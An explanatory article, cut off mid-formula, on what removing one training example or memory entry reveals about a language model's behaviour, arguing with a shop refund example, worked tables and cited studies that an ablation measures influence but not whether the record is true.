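# Removing single training examples or memory entries: what it shows about a language model's behaviour and not about the truth of the record

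## What it means to remove one record and watch the model

In machine learning, an ablation is a test that removes one part of a system to find out what that part was doing. A single-record ablation applies this test to a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it one fragment at a time. The experimenter removes or alters one record that the model draws on, keeps everything else the same, and compares the model's behaviour before and after. A record is one unit of stored information. It can be a training example, a document that the software looks up, or an entry in the memory of an agent (a language model that works through a task in many steps, often using tools).

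People run these experiments to find out where a wrong answer came from, which training examples made the model worse, or whether an agent's notes are worth keeping. The size of the change in the model's behaviour shows how much that behaviour depends on the record, but not whether the record is true.

A shop's customer assistant runs on a language model, and its memory contains the line "The refund window is 30 days." The shop's real policy is 14 days. A customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes, and the assistant replies "30 days". An engineer then deletes the line and asks the same question.

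### Two places where the information sits

A language model draws on its weights and its input. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, and training sets their values. A training program shows the model a stretch of text, checks how well the model predicted it, adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better, and then repeats this with the next example. What the model learns is spread across the weights, and *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) notes how hard it is to correct without costly retraining. If the 30-day figure came from a web page in the training data, no single line in the model holds it for the engineer to delete. She would have to retrain the model without that page, or estimate the result of doing so with a formula called an influence function.

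The input is the text in front of the model when it answers, including the customer's question and whatever the shop's software adds. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how such software retrieves documents from an outside store and inserts them into the prompt as ordinary text. A memory entry works the same way. It is stored outside the weights, and the model reads it only when the software places it in the input. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) finds this division between weights and context common in surveys of the field, though the names vary.

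Augenstein reports that models often ignore text in the input when it conflicts with what they learned in training. The refund line raises the opposite problem, because it may match what the model learned in training. Many shops allow refunds within 30 days, and a model that has read about them may still answer "30 days" after the line is removed.

The log-probability of a text is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. It is zero if the model is certain of the text, and further below zero the less likely the text is. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and is usually the average log-probability of the text's fragments with the sign reversed. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

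### The parts of an ablation

The experimenter first has to decide what counts as the record. This is easy for the refund line but was harder in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), a study of agents that keep written memory files and build towers in a world with only enough blocks for two towers. One agent had learned to make more blocks by shattering rock. When the researchers erased every mention of that technique from its files, its average tower count fell from six to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change. That result shows the effect of removing a piece of knowledge from every passage that carried it. If they had cut only one mention, the agent might have carried on as before, because the remaining mentions held the same information.

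The engineer can then delete the refund line, replace it with neutral text of the same length (such as a line about opening hours), correct it to 14 days, or falsify it further, to 45. These changes can give different results. Deletion shortens the input and shifts the lines that follow, and *Memory in Large Language Models* lists position and length among the things that markedly affect what a model does with its context. Neutral text avoids most of this problem. Falsifying the line can reveal a dependence that deletion misses. If the model would have produced 30 even without the line, deleting it changes nothing, but editing it to 45 may well produce "45 days". In *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026) add a control to their updates and deletions by also changing something unrelated in the memory, which should not change the answer.

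Everything else has to stay fixed, which is easy to get wrong. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) switched a whole memory system on and off, and the version with memory scored 37 percentage points higher on one multiple-choice test. The gap arose because the step that picks the option letter out of the model's reply worked properly in only one version. With the same step in both, the gap was one point. They now recommend comparing the two requests to the model directly, since these should differ in exactly one field. That comparison still misses changes over time. Their version with memory ran first in all eight pairs of runs, over a period in which their servers became about 3.5 times slower. An agent may also write new notes while it answers, so Meng and colleagues start each run from its own copy of the memory.

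The measured behaviour might be the wording of the answer, its meaning, its log-probability, or success at a task. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) show why the choice matters in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. In their example, a model gives the diameter of the moon as "3,475 kilometers", then as "3,475,000 meters" after some training source is removed. A measure based on the loss can show a large change, while one based on meaning shows none because the two lengths are equal. The meaning-based measure would show a change if the new answer were "At least 3,000 kilometers".

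Last, one comparison run is usually too few, because a model can answer the same question differently twice. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) compares one answer given with the information present to four given without it. In the refund case, suppose the assistant said "30 days" with the line in place. The paper's rule would class the line as influential if at most one of the four later answers is still "30 days", as non-influential if three or four are, and would leave it unscored if two are.

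In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a shopping agent in a simulated online store. Its memory was a file of eight workflows. They deleted only Workflow 8, which advised turning to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared, and ran the same 50 shopping tasks with both versions of the file. Without Workflow 8, successful purchases rose from 7 to 14 with one model and from 18 to 23 with another. They ran each condition once and did no significance test, so these gains could partly be luck. Page turns fell from 421 to 181 with one model and from 559 to 246 with the other. This is more convincing evidence, because page turning is the behaviour one would expect that advice to drive.

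### Four properties of a record

**Influence** is how much a stated measure of the model's behaviour changes when the experimenter removes or alters the record. For removal it is a subtraction:

influence = (measure with the record) − (measure without the record)

Suppose the assistant gives the answer "30 days" a probability of 0.90 with the line in its memory and 0.15 without it. The line's influence is 0.75 on the probability and about 1.79 on the log-probability.

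When the record is a training example, the leave-one-out effect is the difference between models trained with it and models trained without it. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) describe two versions of this effect for a model that assigns labels. The memorization score measures how much an example changes the model's chance of giving that example its recorded label. Cross-influence measures how much it changes the model's chance of giving a different example its recorded label. Both use probabilities over many training runs, because different seeds produce slightly different weights even from identical data. They illustrate memorization with a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model trained on it can learn to answer "chair" for that picture, and a model trained without it will not, so the example has a high memorization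 score even though its label is wrong.

**Support** is whether the record states or implies the answer the model gave. The refund line supports "30 days" and does not support "14 days". Worledge and colleagues point out that support does not depend on the model, since the same sources would back the same answer from a different model. They also complain, fairly, that the literature uses "attribution" for both support and influence. A record can influence an answer without supporting it. For example, a memory entry that reads "Keep replies short" may lead the assistant to cut its answer from a paragraph of conditions to "14 days". A record can also support an answer without influencing it, if the model would have given that answer anyway.

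**Correctness** is whether the record is true when the model uses it. That depends on the shop's policy, not on the assistant's answers. Zhou and colleagues state explicitly that their removal test does not check whether the answer is correct. Some records are neither true nor false. Workflow 8, for example, is advice, which can only be judged as good or bad.

**Usefulness** is whether having the record raises the model's score against an independent answer key. It depends on the questions as much as on the record. Suppose the return policy is 14 days and a customer asks whether she can return shoes after ten. The assistant correctly says yes with the false line in memory and says it does not know without it, so the false record is useful on that question. If she asks about day twenty, the same line produces a wrong answer. *ConMem* (2026), a method for deciding which memories an agent should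 keep, compares responses with and without a memory on three kinds of question: those where the memory is relevant, those where it is irrelevant, and those where changed circumstances make relying on it risky.

### What "correct" can mean for a stored record

The definition above counts an out-of-date record as false, but other writers classify such records differently. Suppose the manager wrote in January that refunds run for 30 days, the assistant stored this, and the shop cut the window to 14 days in March. By June the entry still matches its source, but it is out of date and false. If the manager had instead written "14 days, or 30 for members" and the software kept only the 30, the entry would have misreported its source from the start. *Eywa* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, lists these as separate failures: a relevant memory used under the wrong time window, and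 a stored claim that is inconsistent with its source. In general data management, ISO's (2008) data quality model also lists accuracy and currentness separately, according to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25012*.

*LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the period when a value was true from the time when it was recorded in memory. If the manager mentions the March change only in April, the entry is false for a month and nothing in the memory could reveal it. Sometimes nobody mentions the change at all. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and some months later reports a broken leg. The report doesn't explicitly contradict the memory about cycling, but a commuting plan based on that memory would be a bad one. The best model tested scored 55.2% on 400 scenarios of this general kind.

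Whether a record stays accurate also depends on its wording. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of someone who moves from London to Manchester. A record that they live in London becomes inaccurate, but a record that they once lived there does not. By the same logic, "In January the manager gave the refund window as 30 days" will always be true. The assistant's entry has no date, so it is a claim about the refund window today.

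In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) rate the memory entries that reach coding agents. They judge a claim's accuracy in the situation it describes, so a claim about a bug in an earlier software release needs evidence from that release. They rate relevance to the present task separately. A refund note dated January could be rated accurate under this scheme and still be no help to a customer in June, so their accuracy ratings do not measure correctness as defined here.

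*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) argues that correctness has to belong to the whole system over time rather than to single records, because outdated and contradictory entries may coexist in a store. It defines correctness by what the system's queries return, what the system preserves and how it adapts. This seems a reasonable standard for a memory system. A store can hold both the January and the March policy without harm if it returns the March one when a customer asks. The standard is less useful for an ablation, where the experimenter has one particular record and wants to know whether it is true.

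### The refund entry in four situations

Whether an entry influences the model's answer is independent of whether the entry is correct, and the shop example can illustrate every combination. In each case, the policy is 14 days and the question is how long the customer has. Only the entry and the rest of the input differ.

| The entry is | Entry in memory | Rest of the input | Answer with the entry | Answer after removal |
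|---|---|---|---|---|
| influential and false | "30 days" | nothing about refunds | "30 days" | "I don't know the refund window" |
| influential and true | "14 days" | nothing about refunds | "14 days" | "I don't know the refund window" |
| not influential and false | "30 days" | the current policy page, which the assistant follows | "14 days" | "14 days" |
| not influential and true | "14 days" | the current policy page | "14 days" | "14 days" |

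Removing the entry makes a definite answer disappear in both influential cases and has no visible effect in the other two. The engineer has to look up the policy to learn which entry is false.

An assistant's answer can still be wrong when removing a false entry doesn't change it. If the memory holds the false 30-day line twice and no policy page is present, deleting one copy leaves the other, and the assistant replies "30 days" before and after the deletion.

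Whether an entry counts as "not influential" also depends on the measure. In the last row, the policy page alone might give "14 days" a probability of 0.90, and the entry might raise it to 0.97. The reply would be the same with or without the entry, but its log-probability would differ by about 0.07. Xu and colleagues, who read recordings of agents at work without removing anything, give a similar warning about their lowest influence rating. They use "none" when they could not establish any influence, which does not show that the effect was zero.

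## Why a change in behaviour does not show that a record is true

In the refund example, the engineer could tell a false entry from a true one only by looking up the shop's policy. The same limit applies in other cases because it follows from how a record's influence is calculated, and it would remain even in an experiment with unlimited runs and no accidental changes.

### The effect as a difference between averages

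Because answers vary from run to run, the leave-one-out effect is a difference between two expected values, or long-run averages:

effect of r = E[B(D, q)] − E[B(D without r, q)]

Here r is the record, D is the full set of records, q is the query, and B is the measured behaviour, such as the probability of answering "30 days". E is the average over the seeds and any other random choices.

Research on training data and on agent memory uses variants of this formula. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, give the simplest one, V(D) − V(D − {i}), where V is the performance score of a model trained on the data in brackets. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, also vary the rest of the data. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. They compared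 how well models predicted a document when they had trained on it and when they had not. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, apply the same subtraction to an agent's memory. They restart the agent from the same point in a task, with and without one entry, and compare the rewards.

### The argument step by step

1. The effect depends on five things: the text of the record, the other records, the training or prompting procedure, the query, and the measure of behaviour. Anyone who has all five can compute it.
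2. The state of the world is not among the five. The shop's policy may have shaped the record, because a manager read the policy and wrote it down. But once the text exists, a change in the policy does not change the text.
3. Now take two shops with identical assistants and identical memories. The refund window is 30 days in one shop and 14 in the other. Both engineers delete the line "The refund window is 30 days" and ask the same question. In both shops the probability of "30 days" falls from 0.90 to 0.15.
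4. The effect of 0.75 therefore fits a true record and a false one equally well. Neither engineer can tell from it which kind she has.

More runs would only estimate the 0.75 more precisely. A larger effect would not show that the record is true either, since a drop from 1 to 0 could also occur in both shops.

The measured effect of removing a record can still depend on the facts through the other inputs. If the two assistants check the shop's live policy page before they reply, they read different pages, and the effects may differ. The engineer could then learn something about the policy from the ablation, but she would learn more by reading the page. The measured effect can also depend on the facts if the experimenter scores the answers against a key.

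### Whether influence can be weak evidence

The argument holds the other records fixed. In practice nobody knows everything in a large training set, and the records that appear alongside true statements may differ from those alongside false ones. A record's influence on the model's behaviour could then correlate with its truth. This possibility is supported by reasoning rather than by an experiment.

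Independent writers often state the same true facts but tend to make different mistakes. Deleting one statement of a true fact should therefore change a model's behaviour little, because the other statements remain, whereas deleting a lone mistake could change it a lot. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 statements in a training set are true, and that 80% of the true statements and 50% of the false ones have another copy. Suppose also that deleting a statement has a visible effect only when it has no other copy. Deletion then has a visible effect for 180 true statements and 50 false ones. About 78% of these influential statements are true, compared with 90% of all statements, so in this example influence is slight evidence against a record.

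The result would reverse with other invented numbers. Popular misconceptions also have many copies, and so does an old refund policy that twenty websites have repeated. The ablation here is only an indirect way of counting copies, which the engineer can do directly if she can search the training set. It follows from step 2 of the argument that once she knows the other records, she learns nothing more about the world from the effect.

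Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues found that documents with many near-copies generally have small effects. They scored each document by the difference in the share of text fragments predicted correctly between models trained with and without it. In a collection of news articles, two almost identical posts about stock options scored about 0.04, while a press release in capital letters scored 0.65 and a recipe for pork soup 0.58. The highest scores generally went to unconventional text, such as capitals, tables and mixtures of languages. Some very difficult documents scored low because even the models trained on them could not learn them. The score therefore depends heavily on how unusual and how learnable a text is, and neither property has much to do with whether the text is true.

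A small effect can give some evidence that a record is true. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's agreement with a user's suggested answer is independent evidence for that answer if the model would have given it anyway, but adds no evidence if the model gives it only because of the suggestion. By this reasoning, an assistant that still answers "30 days" without the refund line lends the line some support. The strength of that support depends on where the assistant got its answer. If it learned "30 days" from other shops' websites, the support is weak, and in a shop with a 14-day policy it is misleading.

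Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours true answers. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one made by an error generator. He then measured the probability that a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one the generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%.

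The largest of the four main models, with 86 million weights, scored 59.0% when the errors were random, and the three smaller ones scored below 50%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, where the largest model still favoured the correct solution, with a score of 55.6%. These models are tiny by current standards, but runs with up to 3 billion weights also stopped favouring correct solutions when the choice of error followed a pattern they could learn. An outdated policy repeated across many pages is a consistent error of this kind, so it would be unwise to rely on training to filter it out.

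### Scoring against an answer key

An experimenter can check the model's answers against an answer key. Removing a record then measures how much the record helps the model answer correctly, which is easy to mistake for whether the record itself is true.

Suppose the shop has two warehouses, with 10 pairs of a certain shoe in the first and 20 in the second. The assistant's memory lists 12 and 18. The manager asks for the total, and the answer in the key is 30.

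| First record | Second record | Assistant's total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (false) | 18 (false) | 30 | 1 |
| 10 (true) | 18 (false) | 28 | 0 |
| 12 (false) | 20 (true) | 32 | 0 |
| 10 (true) | 20 (true) | 30 | 1 |
| deleted | 18 (false) | none | 0 |
| 12 (false) | deleted | none | 0 |

Both records are false, yet deleting either one, or correcting only the first, lowers the score from 1 to 0. An engineer who kept whichever version scored better would keep the false figure, 12, and discard the true one.

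Adding questions to the key can help, but one more may not be enough. If the key also includes a question about how many pairs are in the first warehouse, correcting the first record gains a point on that question and loses one on the total, so the two versions get the same score. A key with a separate count for each warehouse would expose both errors, but the evidence would then come from whoever counted the shoes, and the engineer could compare the records with that count without running the model.

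Accurate data can also lower a score. Ghorbani and Zou valued medical data from 22 health centres by its contribution to a model that predicts colon cancer. The data from the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, which they suggest is because its patients differed from the rest. In the whole population, older people were more likely to be diagnosed, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly. All of the centre's records could still be accurate. Ghorbani and Zou also found that wrongly labelled examples tend to have low values, which makes the values useful for deciding what to check first. But they state that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the data.

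The usefulness of a memory entry can change from one moment to the next. Guo and colleagues compared an agent's behaviour with and without a memory entry 1,041 times, across 45 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. In 86.9% of the comparisons, the entry made no measurable difference. The average gain was 0.176 just after a failure and 0.029 elsewhere. An entry that correctly gives the location of a mug may therefore help more after a failure, even though it was just as true before.

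### Two copies, and two records that are both needed

When the memory held the refund line twice, deleting one copy changed nothing, so the effect can mislead about influence as well as truth. To put numbers on this, consider two cases, each with two memory entries, A and B:

- **Two copies.** A and B both contain "The refund window is 30 days", and a customer asks about refunds.
- **Both needed.** A contains "Order 512 is a sale item" and B contains "Sale items have a refund window of 7 days". The customer asks about order 512.

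Let the measure be 1 if the assistant gives the answer that the full memory supports, and 0 if it does not.

| Entries present | Two copies | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

With two copies, removing either A or B leaves the measure at 1, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1 − 1 = 0. When the assistant needs both entries, removing either one lowers the measure to 0, so each effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The effects add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although the memory as a whole raises the measure by 1 in both.

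The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward, avoids this mismatch. It adds the records one at a time, notes how much each addition raises the measure, and averages over all possible orders. With two copies, A contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to one half. If both entries are needed, A contributes 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, which is again one half. For n records the formula is

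φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S of records without i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S. Ghorbani and Zou, who brought this value to training data, show that three conditions lead to the formula, apart from a constant factor. A record that never changes the score gets zero, records that always contribute equally get equal values, and values add up when scores do. The number of sets doubles with every extra record, so in practice they sample random orders.

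Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyse the general case of interchangeable records. If m records cover the same thing and losing all of them lowers performance by ρ, each record has a Shapley value of ρ/m, but its leave-one-out effect is 0 whenever m is 2 or more. With ρ = 1, ten copies of the refund line would each have a Shapley value of 0.1 and a leave-one-out effect of 0. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a worked example of the same pattern with clustered data points, in which only the single point that has a cluster to itself has a non-zero leave-one-out effect.

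The Shapley value was one half in both of the cases above, so an engineer who sees only that value can't tell whether deleting one entry would change nothing or remove the answer. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) raises another objection, that an original and its copy receive equal credit, so someone who repackages other people's data earns a share for contributing nothing new. A copy also adds no evidence that a record is true. If the software stored the manager's note twice, the shop would still have only one manager's word for the policy.

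Real language models also show the effect of near-copies. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a model with 1.3 billion weights on random halves of a set of questions and answers. The set contained 1,000 unique records and another 100 records in five versions each: the original and four copies with one random word fragment of the answer replaced. Training on a record reduced the model's loss on that record by an average of 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for those with near-copies. Yet when prompted with the questions, the models gave answers much closer to the recorded text for records with near-copies, with a similarity score of 0.363 against 0.070. The models had therefore learned more of the text of the records that showed the smaller effect.

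The altered copies had nearly as much influence as the originals. For a record with near-copies, the most influential training example had on average only 1.3 times the influence of the second most influential, compared with 9.1 times for a unique record. Replacing a fragment at random can easily make a true answer false, but the model still learned the rest of the text from the altered copy.

Removing both copies together solves this problem if the experimenter knows where they are. In the refund case, it gives the full effect of 1. Guo and colleagues instead test each memory entry with many different selections of the other entries. Some of those selections leave out the duplicate, so the entry's contribution can be measured.

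### Overdetermination

Philosophers call the problem of two copies overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough on its own. It has long been a difficulty for theories that define a cause by what would have happened without it, the best known of which is David Lewis's, from 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that, in Lewis's theory, one event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second, and a chain of such dependences connects a cause to its effect.

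The chain of dependence handles cases with a backup. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing her fire, holds back. The dictator would have died without the first assassin, so his death does not depend directly on her taking aim. But the bullet's flight depends on her taking aim, and once the bullet is in the air, the death depends on the bullet. Memory software can produce the same structure. Suppose it places only the best-matching entry in the prompt. If the engineer deletes that entry, the software fetches the duplicate and the answer stays the same, even though the model had read the deleted entry.

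If both duplicates are in the prompt, there is no such chain to follow. Lewis set these symmetrical cases aside because he thought people had no clear judgement about them. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, consider two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest. In one version either match would burn down the forest, and in the other it takes both. Their definition counts each match as a cause in both versions, because it allows a test under changed circumstances. When either match would be enough, the fire depends on the first match if we suppose that the second had not been lit. To keep almost anything from counting as a cause, they require that the outcome still occur under the changed circumstances as long as the proposed cause is present.

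Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. At 6 to 5 it is 1. The three measures compare as follows for the two memory entries:

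| Value for each entry | Two copies | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |

The degree of responsibility is the only measure that both distinguishes the two cases and gives the copies some credit. It suits small examples best, because finding the smallest set of changes could take very long in a store of thousands of entries. All six numbers would be the same if the entries were false.

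### Influential observations in statistics

Statisticians separated influence from error long before anyone applied the idea to language models. In 1974 Frank Hampel described the influence curve, which gives the change in an estimate when an observation at a given value receives a little extra weight. The influence functions used on neural networks descend from it. In 1977 R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure for regression, the method of fitting a line or a similar formula to data. Cook's distance deletes one observation, fits the line again and adds up the squared changes in all the fitted values:

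Dᵢ = Σⱼ (ŷⱼ − ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎)² / (p s²)

Here ŷⱼ is the fitted value for observation j, ŷⱼ₍ᵢ₎ is the fitted value for j when the model is refitted without observation i, p is the number of fitted coefficients, and s² is the estimated variance of the errors. A related quantity, leverage, measures how strongly an observation can pull the fitted line towards itself because its input is unusual.

Suppose the shop times how long it takes to unpack deliveries. Three deliveries of one crate took one hour each, and one delivery of three crates took six hours. The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of 1.75 hours per crate and misses each of the four observations by 0.75 hours. Deleting a one-crate delivery moves the slope only to 1.82 (Cook's distance about 0.07), while deleting the three-crate delivery moves it to 1.00 (Cook's distance about 9). The large delivery is influential because of its size.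 Its six hours may be right, if the worker got tired, or may be a typing error for three hours. The calculation is the same in both cases, so somebody has to check the time sheet to find out which is true.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, apply the idea to published economics. They ask whether removing a small part of the data would reverse a study's conclusion. Testing every subset is impractical because there are more than a billion ways to remove four observations from 400, which would take over 33 years at one second each. So they estimate each observation's effect from a derivative, pick the most influential ones, and rerun the analysis without them to confirm the result.

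One of their cases is a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on household business profit was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88, so it was not distinguishable from zero. Removing one household changed the estimate to +0.4, and removing 15 changed it to +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant gain.

Removing those households' data could change the result even if nothing was wrong with the data. Broderick and colleagues find the same sensitivity in simulated data where the model is exactly right and there are no gross outliers. The sensitivity comes from a weak signal compared with the noise, and more data of the same kind does not eliminate it if the fraction removed stays the same. They advise researchers to keep such results but to be more careful about applying them to other populations.

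Rankings of chatbots can be just as fragile. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model gives each chatbot i a score θᵢ, such that the probability of i beating j is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ−θⱼ)). Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much lower-ranked model, 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. A language model asked to judge the two votes labelled them atypical. That is a reason to check them, but a vote records what one user preferred, and an unusual preference can be sincere.

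Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other data. For MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. They suggest that the better questions and judges may explain the difference, which would link robustness to data quality. Their basketball results weaken that link. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games swapped the top two teams, and only the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes changed with a smaller percentage removed. False records are unlikely to explain the basketball result, since the results of professional games are public and rarely in doubt.

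## Retraining a model without one example

Suppose the shop's assistant has no refund line in its memory and still answers "30 days". The engineer suspects that the answer comes from one web page in the training data. She could test this directly by training the model twice, once with the page and once without it, and comparing the answers.

The test takes a lot of computation, because each suspect page needs another full training run. It is also unreliable if she runs it only once. Two models trained on the same data can give different answers, so a difference between her two models may not be caused by removing the page.

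### Why two runs differ on the same data

Training starts from random weights. The software shuffles the examples into batches and adjusts the weights once after each batch. Each adjustment is called a step.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the starting weights and the data order affect the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model. Across five runs that varied both, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied, so fixing just one of them removes very little of the noise.

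Training amplifies small differences. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same batches in the same order, with all other randomness switched off. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the two copies reach different solutions, but the same change later in training was not.

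Removing a training example slightly changes the weights at the step where the model would have seen it. If that step comes early, the models trained with and without the example will differ partly because of its text and partly because almost any change at that point would have made them diverge.

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) tested how often the effect of one example stands out from this noise, using every pair of training and test images in small image classifiers. With 150 handwritten digits as training data, the average p-value was 0.33 when the starting weights varied and 0.025 when only the batches varied. With 500 small colour photographs, the averages were 0.69 and 0.49. Training images rarely had a clear and consistent effect on a test image.

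The amount of noise from the random seed varies between models. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) retrained models on random subsets of their data. The seed contributed 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset in an image classifier, but only 0.39 times as much in a GPT-2 language model. Removing one example changes the training data far less than changing the whole subset, so the ratio for a single example would be much higher.

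### Paired seeds

An experimenter can cancel some of the noise by using the same seed for the run with the example and the run without it. The variance of the difference between two runs is

Var(with − without) = Var(with) + Var(without) − 2 Cov(with, without)

Suppose each run's loss has a standard deviation of 0.008. If the two runs are independent, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 0.011. If a shared seed gives the losses a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to about 0.004.

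Pairing works only if nothing else changes. Deleting an example would move every later example up one place and change all the later batches. Experimenters avoid this by putting other text in its place or, as Nguyen and colleagues did, by leaving it in the batch and giving it zero weight in the loss. The hardware also has to do its arithmetic the same way each time, because even a rounding difference can grow. If these conditions are met, the two runs are bit-identical (every weight matches to the last digit) until the step where the example appears.

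The experimenter then repeats the pair with many seeds and averages the differences. *LoRIF* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate influence, used this design to check its estimates. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one small GPT-2 model on 1,024 text sequences and 50 more models, each with one sequence missing, or 2,550 runs in total.

### One passage in 32 language models

Speck and Shepard (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Learned, Then Lost*. They trained 32 GPT-2 models from scratch, each with 124 million weights, on web text totalling about 2.5 billion tokens, the text fragments that a model reads and predicts. Each run had 9,536 steps, and each step used a batch of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens. At step 200, they replaced one row of that step's batch. They chose that step because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, had just reached its maximum.

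There were four conditions, each with the same eight seeds:

- **Attested subject.** The new row contained a passage about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964.
- **Fabricated subject.** It contained a passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist for the Beatles.
- **Random characters.** It contained keyboard noise.
- **Twin.** The original row stayed in place.

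Each inserted text was 194 tokens long, and the rest of the new row was the same in all three cases. Speck and Shepard matched the two prose passages so that they changed the batch's gradient by the same amount to within 0.14%. They also confirmed that, for each seed, all four models had identical weights at step 199.

To test whether a model had learned a passage, they compared it with the model that had the same seed but was trained on the other prose passage. The two models' training text was identical except for the 194 tokens. The table shows the advantage of the model trained on the passage, in nats per token. A nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms, and a gain of 0.04 nats means that the model gives each token about 4% more probability on average.

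| Passage | Gain 50 steps later | Gain at the end | Minimum detectable effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington (fabricated) | 0.039 | 0.0095 (p = 0.25) | 0.025 |
| Nicol (attested) | 0.044 | −0.0093 (p = 0.71) | 0.079 |

Fifty steps after the insertion, the gain was positive for both passages in all eight seeds. By the end of training, it was no longer detectable for either passage.

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the 0.039 gain for the Harrington passage had lasted until the end, the experiment would probably have detected it. It might well have missed a lasting gain of 0.044 for the Nicol passage, which is only a little more than half the minimum detectable effect of 0.079. So there is good evidence that the models lost what they had learned from the Harrington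 passage, but only weak evidence that they lost what they had learned from the Nicol passage.

The paired models drifted apart during training, so pairing cancelled much less of the noise in the finished models and the experiment became less sensitive. Speck and Shepard's test statistics imply that the standard deviation of the paired differences rose from about 0.009 at step 249 to 0.022 at the end for the Harrington passage, and from about 0.011 to 0.068 for the Nicol passage.

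The choice of comparison also mattered. When Speck and Shepard compared models with the unaltered twins instead, the largest difference at the end was 0.052 nats, in models scored on a passage those models had never seen. The difference was in the same direction for all eight seeds. They attributed it to a drift shared by all the altered runs. An experimenter with only the twins for comparison could easily have mistaken this drift for an effect of the passage.

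### Distance in weights and change in function

The passage scores were a later addition. The main measure that Speck and Shepard had registered in advance was the loss barrier, which tests whether two models have reached the same kind of solution. They mixed the weights of two finished models in different proportions and measured the loss of each mixture on unseen text. For weights θ₁ and θ₂, loss L and mixing proportion a, the barrier is

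barrier = maximum over a of { L(aθ₁ + (1−a)θ₂) − [aL(θ₁) + (1−a)L(θ₂)] }

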